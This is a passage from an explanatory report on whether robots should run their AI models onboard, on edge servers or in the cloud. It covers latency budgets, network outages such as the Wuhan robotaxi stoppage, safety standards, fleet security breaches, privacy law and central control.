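Catching a ball leaves much less time, because a gentle throw from 2.5 metres away arrives in half a second. With the table tennis robot's 67-millisecond delay, the longest reaction time is about 133 milliseconds, or twice the delay. An extra 100 milliseconds on the network raises the longest reaction time to 333 milliseconds, which leaves the arm a sixth of a second to reach the ball. A server in the same building might be fast enough, but a distant one would not.

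Balance is harder still, because a small error grows while the robot waits. A humanoid with its centre of mass one metre above its feet tips over like an upside-down pendulum. Once it starts to fall, its lean grows about 1.6-fold in 150 milliseconds and fourfold in 450. Black and colleagues tested walking only in simulation. A remote model can choose where a humanoid walks, but the program that keeps it upright has to run onboard.

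None of these methods makes it safe to rely on a remote model when a robot touches a person. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 7.5 centimetres in 150 milliseconds and 22.5 centimetres in 450. If somebody steps in front of it, the queue still holds movements the model computed when the space was empty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a longer queue tolerates more delay but can also prolong outdated behaviour.

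## What happens to reliability and physical safety when the connection fails?

In July 2026 the robot company Sunday moved the AI model of its home robot, Memo, from the cloud onto the robot because network jitter had become a dominant cause of failure. Network faults can only be a dominant cause of failure once the model itself rarely fails, and Memo has reached that point for at least one household job. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that, in a test the company ran and graded itself, the robot folded and stacked laundry in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%, in rooms new to the model. At that success rate, a network that spoiled one fold in a hundred would more than double the failures.

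### How many late answers are too many?

A successful fold took a median of 2 minutes and 13 seconds. A robot that requests two action chunks per second would make 266 requests in that time and 7,200 in an hour. Even if 99.9% of the answers arrived on time, about seven an hour would be late.

| Answers on time | Late answers per hour | Folds without a late answer |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 144 | 0.5% |
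| 99.9% | 7.2 | 77% |
| 99.99% | 0.7 | 97% |
| 99.999% | 0.07 | 99.7% |

If every late answer ruined a fold, 99.997% of answers would have to arrive on time to match Memo's success rate, even if the model made no mistakes.

If the robot keeps a queue of actions, the connection can be much less reliable. Suppose each chunk of actions covers one second of motion and the robot requests a new chunk every half second. If one answer is missing, the robot still has the second half of the old chunk, and it runs out of actions only if the next answer is missing too. If 0.1% of answers go missing independently, that happens about once in a million requests, or once every 139 hours.

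However, network failures tend to come in bursts. A restarting router or a metal shelf between the robot and the access point affects every message until the problem ends. One 3.6-second outage an hour also makes 0.1% of answers late, but it empties the queue every time, so the robot stops once an hour instead of once in 139 hours. A builder who knows only that a network works 99.9% of the time can't tell how often the robot will stop.

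The Next Web gives a rule for deciding whether a remote model is fast enough for a job:

average delay + k × standard deviation of the delay ≤ time available.

The builder chooses k according to how rare late answers have to be. With k = 3, the builder would have to allow 25 + 3 × 50 = 175 milliseconds for the busy Wi-Fi network in the Microsoft study, seven times its average delay. If delays followed a bell curve, about one answer in 740 would take longer than that. Network delays usually have a longer tail, and if the shape of the distribution is unknown, the rule guarantees only that at most one answer in ten will be later. Measuring the slowest answers directly is safer. The rule doesn't cover outages, in which no answer arrives.

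### One fault, many robots

A robot that runs its AI model in the cloud depends on the radio link, the internet connection, the server and the program on it all working at once. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four work together 0.999⁴ = 99.6% of the time. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year would lose about eight hours to these failures. With an onboard computer that works 99.9% of the time, it would lose two hours.

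Suppose a shared server and an onboard computer each work 99.9% of the time. With either one, a company with 56 robots loses 112 robot-hours a year. Onboard computers mostly fail one at a time, so the other 55 robots can take over the work, but a server failure stops all 56 for two hours.

A second server should help most if the two fail independently, because both would then be down for only about seven seconds in a 2,000-hour year. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a power cut, a faulty software update or a deliberate attack, the fleet stands still for about 12 minutes a year, a hundred times as long. Onboard computers can also fail together if the company sends the same faulty update to every robot.

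Driverless taxis have already failed in this way. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic officer counted at least 100 stopped cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go has more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some passengers were stuck inside for nearly two hours because getting out meant stepping into heavy traffic. There were several collisions, but nobody reported an injury.

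The cause is still uncertain. Police reported only a system failure. An article on the Chinese site iFeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stops to lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed safety response. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), one passenger said a customer-service worker had blamed a network fault. Baidu had not published an explanation by early September, so the lost connection is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

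Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) points out that robotaxi companies typically run routing, navigation and remote assistance for the whole fleet on shared cloud systems. A car that runs its driving model onboard can therefore still depend on a connection, because its software may stop the car whenever it can't reach those systems.

The outage lasted hours, but Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan until August, when it returned in outlying districts. At the peak of 20 rides per car per day reported by FintecDaily, 1,000 cars would have provided up to 2.4 million rides in four months. China also suspended permits for robotaxis for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). A robot company could greatly underestimate the cost of a server failure if it counts only the working hours lost during the failure.

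Remote support can also fail when the servers are working, because an emergency can make every machine request help at once. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote team to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Tech Brew reports that the mobile network was down too.

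Suppose 500 cars each request help once an hour and each answer takes a person 30 seconds. That is about four hours of work per hour, which five people can handle. If a blackout makes each car request help ten times an hour, the company needs 42 people, and with only five a backlog forms quickly. A GPU server with capacity for an ordinary day can be overloaded in the same way if, say, a fallen pallet makes every robot in a warehouse request a new plan.

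Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, a law-school centre, so a remote team that treats each car separately may be unable to clear the jam. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that a fleet can cope with an earthquake (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). An earthquake could cut the power and the network just when the cars need the most help.

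### What the robot does when the answers stop

The simplest protection is a time limit on every remote action, so that the robot discards actions that are too old. Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, makes this part of a wider design. Ando, who works at a Panasonic research centre in Singapore, argues that a robot should treat a model's output as a proposal instead of a command. Each proposal would state:

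- what the model is trying to do, and which tested skill it wants to use
- what has to be true beforehand, such as a free workspace
- limits on speed, force and distance from people
- how certain the system is about the scene
- when the proposal expires, for example after 500 milliseconds
- what to do if a check fails: stop, retreat, ask, or hand over to a human operator.

In Ando's design, the cloud can suggest plans, a nearby edge server can approve, change or reject them, and the robot keeps final control over moving and stopping. Ando has not tested the design on a robot. A robot whose edge server has failed gets no approvals, so the fallback has to be on the robot already.

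A time limit of 500 milliseconds is fairly strict for current action models. If the limit runs from when the cameras record the scene and the chunk arrives 150 milliseconds later, the robot has 350 milliseconds left. At 50 actions per second, it can use 17 of π0's 50 actions before they expire. The time limit therefore cuts short the long queue that carries a robot through a network gap. As a compromise, the limit can depend on speed. If a builder accepts 5 centimetres of movement based on an old picture, an arm moving at half a metre per second has 100 milliseconds, and one moving at a fifth of that speed has 500. The robot can then slow down as its information ages, instead of continuing at full speed and stopping suddenly.

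Heartbeat checks can reveal a lost connection before the actions run out. The server sends a tiny message at a fixed interval, for instance every 50 milliseconds, and the robot assumes a failure when several in a row are missing. With a limit of three missing messages, it reacts after about 150 milliseconds. On the Wi-Fi links in *BLADE*, where data sometimes stopped for 200 milliseconds, this would cause frequent false alarms. With a limit of six, the robot would ignore such gaps but take 300 milliseconds to notice a real failure. The message should come from the program that runs the model, because a server can keep answering network tests after that program has frozen.

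Unnecessary stops disrupt work. Gaganam (2026), who argues for computing close to the robot in *Closing the latency gap*, warns that modest network latency can turn a workstation shared by people and robot arms into "a stop-and-go bottleneck". Workers may also be tempted to loosen the limits on a robot that keeps stopping for no visible reason.

When the connection has clearly failed, a smaller local model can take over. It needs far less skill than the remote one if its only job is to finish the current movement, put the object down and move out of the way. SmolVLA, for example, takes up about 0.9 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and would fit on the smallest Jetson board. The robot has to keep the local model loaded all the time, which uses some of the memory that offloading was meant to save. The local model has to start from wherever the remote model left off, perhaps with a cup half out of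 the rack, so its developers would need to train and test it on such interrupted tasks.

Other designs use the local model all the time. Stanford HAI describes an earlier project in which the robot runs its own perception model and queries the cloud only when a better answer is worth the wait. When the connection fails, such a robot becomes less accurate but can keep working.

The last fallback is a controlled stop. A machine can cut the power at once, brake first and then cut the power, or brake and keep its motors powered to hold its position. The distance it covers is

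stopping distance = speed × time to notice + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

If a wheeled robot moving at 1.5 metres per second detects the failure after 300 milliseconds and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it travels 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres before stopping. If a person steps into that space, the robot's own sensors have to trigger a harder stop, because the heartbeat check detects only the lost connection.

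### When stopping is dangerous

The Wuhan cars stopped, apparently because their makers had programmed them to do so in a failure, and some stopped in the fast lane. A warehouse or hospital robot that stops in a doorway is less dangerous, but it can block an escape route or a trolley carrying a patient.

A walking robot falls over if its power is cut. If a 60-kilogram humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, it releases about 470 joules, as much as a 12-kilogram weight falling four metres. The robot also topples if its joints lock halfway through a step. It has to complete the step, bring its feet into a stable position and perhaps kneel before it switches off.

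Stopping can be dangerous when a robot is holding a load. Some grippers open when they lose power. Even with a perfect grip, a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot water above a child is dangerous, and its motors heat up for as long as they hold the weight. If a person is carrying the other end of a table, a sudden stop can pull it out of their hands. To set the load down, the robot needs enough onboard perception to find a clear surface.

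Stopping can also prolong the connection failure. A robot that loses its signal in a corridor and waits there for instructions will stay disconnected until somebody moves it or the signal improves. It may do better to drive back to the last place where the network worked, which requires a local map and obstacle avoidance.

### Choosing where to contact the cloud

A robot with data on where coverage is poor can avoid requesting instructions there. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (Liu, Ohsita and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that chooses where a mobile robot should be when it sends its next request.

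The robot in their simulation drives through an office building at up to 0.22 metres per second. A stand-in for a cloud model gives it one target at a time, 5 to 6 metres ahead, and takes about six seconds to answer. To keep moving, the robot needs the next target before it reaches the present one. It first estimates how long a request will take:

time needed = upload + computing + download + an allowance for variation.

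The planner then looks for places on the way to its target where the signal is strong enough to send. Each must be followed by a place with enough signal to receive the answer, and the drive between the two must take at least half a second longer than the time needed. The planner picks the qualifying place that adds the least travel, with the detour limited to four seconds. After sending, it avoids areas with a weak signal and tries not to reach the target too early.

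Location matters so much because a wireless link degrades abruptly. Engineers measure signal strength in dBm, where a value closer to zero is stronger. By the paper's formulas, uploading a 5-megabyte observation takes about a tenth of a second at −75 dBm, about nine seconds at −84, and more than a day at −87. A robot that gets quick answers in one spot can therefore stop getting them after moving a few steps along a corridor.

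The researchers simulated 55 runs for each method and each distance between targets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its destination.

| Method | Targets 5 m apart | 5.5 m | 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at each target and wait for the next | 41.8 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| Send a request every 10 seconds | 78.2 | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| Drive only where the signal is at least −84 dBm | 0 | 12.7 | 45.5 |
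| Send early, without choosing the place | 65.5 | 78.2 | 90.9 |
| Choose the place | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |

Staying in areas of strong signal did worst with targets 5 metres apart because many targets lay outside those areas and the robot could find no permitted route. A robot that chooses only where to make its request can drive through a dead zone as long as it has its next instruction. The gap between the last two rows is good evidence that where the robot makes its request matters, at least with targets 5 or 5.5 metres apart.

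The new planner has a smaller advantage over a robot that sends requests often. At 5 metres, a robot that sent a request every 5 seconds succeeded in 48 of 55 runs, compared with 52 for the new planner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the new planner sent about half as many requests, 18 per run instead of 37, which helps when a server charges per request or serves many robots.

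Liu and colleagues built the signal map from real Wi-Fi measurements, but the robot planned with the same map that determined its simulated connection, so the map was never wrong. In a real building, people, closed doors and other devices change the signal from minute to minute, which would make planning harder. A request also failed if it took longer than 15 seconds, and the researchers leave to later work what the robot should do when no suitable place exists. Sending less data would also help. The 5-megabyte upload is about a hundred times as large as π0's three compressed images, which would take less than a fifth of a second to send even at −84 dBm.

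### What do safety rules require?

Safety standards for machines generally set a required reliability for each safety function, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit near people, but rarely specify which computer must perform it. Robot safety functions are commonly required to meet performance level d, which permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A connection that delivers seven late answers an hour falls far short of that if each late answer could cause an injury.

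Safety-rated communication handles this by stopping the machine when a message is late. Under the standard IEC 61784-3, the sender numbers its messages and adds check codes, and the receiver puts the machine into a safe state if a message is missing, damaged or late. The network between them can be ordinary, even wireless, because the two ends detect its faults. A common design rule lets communication contribute only 1% of the permitted failure rate, which for performance level d means at most one undetected dangerous error per hundred million hours.

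A remote safety function is therefore possible in principle, but it makes the robot stop whenever the network falters. It also works only for a machine that is safe when it stops. ISO 10218 does restrict remote control in one situation: while a person is operating the robot with a hand-held control, nobody may start it from elsewhere.

Home robots fall under a different standard, ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. Existing rules largely treat a robot without power as safe, but a humanoid has to balance, so it needs another definition of a safe state.

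Under the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, a failed or faulty connection in a wirelessly controlled machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer can choose how to achieve that. A robot that runs its action model in the cloud can comply if it reaches a safe state by itself when the connection drops, but the manufacturer has to show that it does.

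China has gone further for road vehicles with its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers cars that drive themselves under certain conditions (Level 3) and cars that need no driver within their permitted area (Level 4). TechNode reports that the final text includes rules on remote assistance. According to CCTV News (2026), these systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, and the standard specifies when and how the car must bring itself into a state of minimal risk.

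Earlier drafts show that the authorities didn't want cars to depend on a remote connection. iFeng reports that under the June 2026 draft, a car with an unstable connection or no remote help has to handle the situation with its own system. Internet Info Agency (2026) likewise describes Level 4 cars that manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself. An earlier version still allowed remote help after a collision or malfunction or at a passenger's request, and required companies to monitor the connection, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). EVMagz adds that a safe stop could include changing lanes so that the car doesn't obstruct traffic, a requirement the cars in Wuhan would have failed.

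These rules don't apply to a robot in a kitchen or a warehouse, but they are the clearest official statement so far of what a machine may leave to a remote system. They allow a car to receive help over the network as long as it can operate without that help.

### The reply from those who favour offloading

Supporters of offloading can accept all of this, because they would keep motor control and safety on the robot anyway. When the connection fails, the robot loses working time, but its own safety functions still prevent collisions. Chiam and colleagues expect the largest builders, such as Nvidia and Google DeepMind, to choose this design. They expect smaller companies, including Sunday, to start with models that fit onboard, because their robots work in narrow, controllable settings, and to move to whichever mix of onboard and cloud computing works best as they grow.

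Sunday's case only partly fits that forecast. Memo's published result covers a single job, though in many unfamiliar rooms, and Sunday moved in the opposite direction, from the cloud to the robot. One company's decision doesn't settle the question, because a home with ordinary Wi-Fi is among the hardest places to offload computing from. A factory with wired servers and a private 5G network would have far fewer outages.

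Onboard computing can also be unsafe. In the Microsoft study, the weakest Jetson board sometimes updated its map too late for the robot to avoid an obstacle, with no network involved. Moving the heavy models to a server frees the local computer for obstacle avoidance. Builders can also get much of this protection by running the safety functions on a separate small processor, as industrial robots commonly do.

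Local safety functions also don't catch every dangerous mistake. Speed limits, force limits and keep-out zones are easy to check on the robot. But if a cup moves while the robot is still running an old chunk of actions, the robot can pour boiling water onto the table without exceeding its speed limit. Ando similarly argues that existing standards don't by themselves deal with actions that are dangerous because of what they mean. For such tasks, the age of the action model's information matters to safety even when every certified safety function works.

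## How does offloading change security, privacy and control over the robot?

An attacker who controls the server behind a robot's action model can make the robot do harm with movements that stay within every speed and force limit. There seems to be no public report of such an attack on a working robot. The closest documented case involves Eiliko, a talking toy robot made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Verge, reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal got into the company's online service and changed how the language model behind a reporter's Eiliko responded. The toy then said that the Earth was flat and, in a later test, gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could have made similar changes to the whole fleet at once.

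### Attacks through the server and through the robot

A robot that runs its models onboard may still connect to its maker's servers for a phone app, updates and fault reports. Several of the widest security exposures of 2026 came through such services. Azdoufal was trying to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller when he found that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that Hookii's robot lawnmowers all shared the same login details. The table adds cases from Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) and IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

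| Robot | Where the fault lay | What it exposed | Robots within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI vacuum | Central server | Live cameras, microphones, floor plans | Nearly 7,000 in 24 countries |
| Hookii lawnmower | Robot and central server | Commands and location data | 267 |
| Eiliko toy | Central service | 13 million conversations, the robot's behaviour | 68,000 |
| Shark vacuum | Cloud permissions | Commands; on some models, camera and home map | Others in the same cloud region, possibly hundreds of thousands |
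| Four Unitree models, 2025 | Robot | Full control | Those within Bluetooth range |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Robot and cloud service | Full control | Those within Bluetooth range |

The 2025 flaw in Unitree's robots shows that an attacker can take over a robot without going through a remote model. It affected two four-legged robots and two humanoids, and the researchers warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby. They first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. After they published their findings in September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) still call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot.

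We cannot tell from these cases whether remote models make break-ins more common, because researchers tend to study robots they can afford to buy, and the faults were mostly in logins and permissions, which have little to do with where the AI model runs. But a remote action model adds another server to protect, and the robot may accept new movements from it twice a second. Limits on speed, force and working area reduce what a hijacked server can do, as long as the server cannot change them.

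With an edge server, a break-in may reach only the robots in one building. Suppose a company has 5,600 robots spread evenly over 100 buildings, and each building's server has a 1% chance of a break-in per year. The company should then expect an average of one break-in a year, affecting 56 robots. A cloud service with better security might have a 0.1% chance, which lowers the average to 5.6 robots a year, but a single break-in would affect all 5,600. Both percentages are invented for the example, and a company would struggle to find real ones. An attacker may also be able to break into many of the edge servers at once if they all run the same faulty software.

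### Who sees the video?

A robot that sends three images to an action model twice a second uploads about 173,000 images in an eight-hour shift. At π0's image size, with the compression assumed in VLA-Perf, that is 2.7 GB. The images are small, but they can still show who is in the room and what they are doing. A local edge server can process them without sending them outside the building. Cognite, an industrial software company, has a stricter setup for a workplace humanoid, which sends its data over an isolated Wi-Fi network with no route to the internet, according to the company's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice*.

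Running the model on the robot keeps video private only if nothing else on the robot sends it out. In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that a Unitree G1 sent a report on its battery, joints and running programs to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its operator. The researchers saw camera and microphone streams inside the robot but could not confirm that it sent them anywhere. They measured about 1 Mbps on the main connection, thousands of times the average rate needed to send a 4.5 KB report every five minutes. The robot may have been sending other data, or the measurement may have caught a short burst.

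Companies differ in what they state about the data they receive:

- Boston Dynamics makes the four-legged robot Spot, which works without an internet connection. Its routine reports leave out images, audio and detailed 3D scans, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*. Fuller logs can include images, and the customer decides whether to send them. The company deletes these logs after six months unless it still needs them. It also encrypts them, so customers cannot check what they contain.
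- 1X requires early buyers of its home robot NEO to agree that employees can see through the cameras and steer the robot, as Ynetnews' *NEO* reports. Owners choose the hours when this may happen, and 1X promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear.
- Sunday states that Memo does not need to learn from people steering it remotely in the home. That covers training but doesn't rule out sending video for other reasons.
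- Google treats paying and non-paying customers differently. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), it does not use images from paid services to improve its products, but human reviewers may look at images from unpaid ones. A later summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks terms of service, describes the same division.

NEO's cameras would send video out of the home during remote control even if every AI model ran onboard. A buyer who cares about privacy therefore has to ask about training, repairs and remote help as well as inference.

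The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to send robot video to the cloud, but they need a legal basis and a defined purpose, and they may collect no more than that purpose requires. CMS's *Data protection and Physical AI*, a law firm's guide from July 2026, recommends processing data on the robot first, then on an edge server, and sending to the maker's cloud only what the whole fleet needs. The guide also covers several points that a robot builder could easily miss:

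- A private household is largely exempt from the GDPR, but the company that processes the household's video in its cloud is not.
- A passer-by cannot realistically consent to a robot's cameras. The operator has to show that its interest in using them outweighs the passer-by's interests, which is easier if the robot processes images itself and discards them at once.
- Replacing the cameras with depth sensors does not make the data anonymous, because body shape and gait can identify a person. A map of someone's home can be personal data too.
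- A maker that wants to train its models on customers' video needs a separate legal basis for that.
- If the cloud provider is outside the EU, or support staff there can see through the cameras, the rules on international transfers apply as well.
- In Germany, an employer generally has to involve the works council, because data from a robot fleet also records how employees move and work.

An edge server can avoid the international transfer and reduce the number of companies that handle the video, but these duties still apply. The United States has no comprehensive privacy law for social robots, according to *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of robots in the home. The US children's privacy law is also a poor fit for these robots, because a robot can collect data about a child without collecting it directly from the child.

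People may be uncomfortable with a robot even if it processes data locally. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers limited the number of photos, processed images locally where they could and gave families a privacy switch, but some participants still found the robot intrusive.

### When the company changes or ends the service

In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children aged 5 to 10, would soon stop working. An investor had withdrawn at the last minute, and Embodied could not pay refunds. Nothing was wrong with the robots themselves, but according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), they needed a constant connection to a cloud AI system to hold conversations, tell jokes and play games.

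Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, a letter to customers, then offered a way to keep the robots running, with software that owners could run at home in place of the company's servers. Owners had to install a final update on the robot and set up the software themselves, and the servers would close by 30 January 2025 at the latest. Embodied offered no technical support and no guarantee that any of it would work, and it referred questions to an online forum. Owners who missed the news or could not follow the instructions were left with a robot that no longer worked.

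If a company with a fleet of industrial robots loses access to its cloud provider, control of the model matters more than the location of the GPU. A company with its own copy of the model can rent GPUs from another provider or buy a server. If it pays per request for a model it cannot copy, it has to find a different model, and perhaps retrain it, before its robots can work again.

Price rises are a milder version of the same problem. Google's 2024 terms let it change prices 30 days after posting the new ones. If each request costs a tenth of a cent, as assumed earlier, the requests from 56 robots that each make two per second for 2,000 hours a year would cost about $806,000. A 20% increase would add about $161,000 a year, almost the price of the eight-card server in the earlier comparison.

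A vendor can also replace the model with a new version that is better on average but worse at one customer's job. Reliably detecting a ten-point drop in success rate takes roughly 300 attempts per version, so a customer with many tasks may be unable to test them all before the vendor withdraws the old version. An onboard model stays the same until somebody updates it, although its maker may eventually stop fixing security flaws. The contract can limit what the robot may do. For example, ConductAtlas lists safety-critical uses of Google's robotics models among those the terms forbid.

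### Correcting or stopping a whole fleet

Central control makes some faults much easier to fix. SharkNinja corrected its vacuum flaw on its own servers in July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything. Unitree closed the cloud part of the G1 EDU flaw that month, but the rest required new software on each robot. The new software came out on 1 September, and the researcher who found the flaw has not checked whether it works, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Repairs to robots are often hard to confirm. A database launched in December 2026 has evidence of a fix for only about half of robot flaws (127 of 255), compared with 90% of flaws in AI software.

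The operator of a remote model can also check each answer before it reaches the robot. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* describes a cloud filter that kept Moxie's conversations with children to safe topics. A similar filter for an action model might block an attempt to pour boiling water near a child, though judging a movement is probably harder than judging a sentence. Each check would add delay.

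Much of the monitoring does not require a remote model. Spot reports falls and collisions to Boston Dynamics whenever it is online, unless a customer with the Enterprise version turns this off. These reports can reveal a fault too rare for any single owner to notice. But they arrive after the fall or collision, whereas a central filter could prevent it.

Switching off a remote model stops new actions for every robot that uses it, including a stolen one. An onboard model keeps working until it receives a stop command, which a thief can block by keeping the robot offline. But a central switch lets an attacker, a mistaken employee or a government stop every robot at once. The stopped taxis in Wuhan showed that a mass stop can be dangerous.

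A robot that runs its model onboard stores the model's weights, the parameters that may have cost its developer millions of dollars to train, so a thief who steals the robot also takes the weights. Encryption makes them harder to copy, but the robot has to decrypt them to use them. If the model runs remotely, the thief gets at most the small fallback model. A break-in at the server could still expose the main model's weights, and keeping them off the robot doesn't help if the developer has already published them, as with OpenVLA.

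Central updates can spread a new error as fast as they fix an old one. If an update caused one dangerous movement per 10,000 working hours, a fleet of 10,000 robots that each work eight hours a day would make about eight dangerous movements on the first day. A careful operator would try the update on 100 robots first, but in a week they would work only 5,600 hours, and there would be a 57% chance of seeing no dangerous movement. Small trials catch common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Onboard updates have the same problem, and they are harder to reverse if some robots are offline.

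Central oversight also gives the operator a lot of power over other people's robots. The operator can forbid a task for commercial or political reasons as easily as for safety, and the video it uses to find errors also shows how employees work. Robot studies have concentrated on delay, cost and task success, so it is hard to judge whether the safety benefit outweighs these drawbacks. A useful test would measure how many dangerous actions a central monitor catches in time, how many harmless ones it blocks, and how long it takes to bring a whole fleet to a safe state.

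## Which computations should stay on the robot?

The layer that keeps Figure's humanoid balanced has 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second. In VLA-Perf, a message takes about 5 milliseconds to cross a Wi-Fi 7 network and return, so every motor command from a server would arrive at least five commands late. Offloading this layer would also save little, because its parameters take up 20 megabytes and reading them 1,000 times a second uses about 7% of Jetson Thor's memory bandwidth.

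A planning model is far larger and runs much less often. The robot can finish putting away the cup in its hand while the model computes where the other clean cups belong. Most layers of a robot's software resemble one of these two examples, so it is fairly easy to decide whether to run them on the robot or in the cloud.

| Computation | Time limit | Computing needed | If an answer is missing | Where to run it, and why |
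|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | 1 to 10 ms | Very little | The robot can injure someone | On the robot, on a separate processor, so that neither a network fault nor a crashed AI model can block it |
| Balance and motor control | 1 to 5 ms | Little | The robot falls or jerks | On the robot, because the network trip alone takes too long |
| Obstacle avoidance | A few tenths of a second at walking pace | Moderate, about 2 GB of memory | The robot hits something | On the robot, because a mid-range Jetson board is fast enough |
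| Action generation | 100 to 200 ms for a handover, longer if objects lie still | Heavy, usually 2 to 14 billion parameters | The arm pauses or acts on an old picture | On the robot or an edge server; in the cloud only for slow work |
| Mapping | Seconds to minutes | Heavy, and the largest power draw | The robot uses an older map | On an edge server or in the cloud, because the robot can wait |
| Planning | 1 to 10 seconds | Heavy, in short bursts | The robot finishes its current step and waits | In the cloud or on an edge server, because large models help most here |
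| Conversation | A second or two | Heavy, in short bursts | The person waits for a reply | In the cloud, because a late reply is only annoying |

Some offloaded jobs still need a little onboard storage or computing. A robot that maps in the cloud should keep a copy of the latest map in case the connection fails. A robot that holds conversations through the cloud should still recognise the word "stop" onboard, which takes a tiny model.

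The amount of work worth offloading also depends on how varied the robot's job is. Chiam and colleagues point out that a robot with one repetitive job needs little planning, so its whole model can stay onboard. A general-purpose robot has much more to offload.

### Why splitting one model is slow but two levels can work

VLA-Perf found that splitting π0 between a server and the robot usually makes it slower than running it entirely on a Thor, which may seem to conflict with planning on a server and moving on the robot. The table breaks the calculation by Jiang and colleagues into steps, with times in milliseconds. The totals for the split are sums of their figures.

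| Step | 10,000 Mbps cable | Wi-Fi 7 | 5G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the images | 0.1 | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| Run vision and language on the B100 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Download the intermediate results | 12.4 | 43.7 | 257.7 |
| Run the action part on Thor | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Total for the split | 41 | 75 | 301 |
| Whole model on Thor | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Whole model on the B100 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 27.8 |

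Over either wireless network, the 15-megabyte download takes longer than all the other steps combined. Even if the download were instant, the split would be slower over Wi-Fi than using the server alone, because Thor takes 26 milliseconds to run the action part and the B100 takes less than one.

In a two-level system, the action part starts each run with new camera images and the backbone's latest results, which may be a fifth of a second old, instead of waiting for the backbone to run again. Jiang and colleagues estimated the gain on Thor with the backbone limited to five runs per second. The backbone then takes 5 × 20.3 = 101 milliseconds of every second. The other 899 milliseconds are enough for 27.8 runs of the vision encoder and action part, compared with 19 when every run includes the backbone. The estimate is approximate because they knew of no widely used open model of this kind and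 assumed that feeding the new images to the action part takes almost no time.

That calculation assumes both levels run on the same computer, so it leaves out sending results from one level to the other over a network. Sending 15 megabytes five times a second would take about 620 Mbps per robot. VLA-Perf assumes a 5G download speed of 500 Mbps, so a single robot would overload the connection. Five robots would overload Wi-Fi 7.

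The message between the levels therefore has to be small as well. At the same rate, CloudEdgeVLA's half-megabyte features would need about 20 Mbps. A written plan such as "carry the bowls to the counter" takes less than 100 bytes. It also stays valid longer than a detailed description of the scene, since the bowls will still belong on the counter a second later, even though the gripper has moved.

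If a robot already has a Thor, moving π0's backbone to a server gains little speed. Thor could run the rest of the model 31 times a second, compared with 27.8 for the whole model, an improvement of 11%. A server makes more sense if the backbone is too large for the robot. For example, Thor could not run a backbone with 32 billion parameters even five times a second.

The same reasoning applies to robots with weaker boards. A robot that cannot run the whole model at a useful speed has more to gain from a split, as long as the network delay does not spoil the task. *ActECC* (2026), a paper on dividing VLAs between a robot and the cloud, describes this split as effective for robots with limited onboard computing. Its system also adjusts how much of each action chunk the robot may use, because the network delay keeps changing. The paper's finding is compatible with VLA-Perf's result, which uses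 a Thor as the onboard computer.

### What companies had chosen by late 2026

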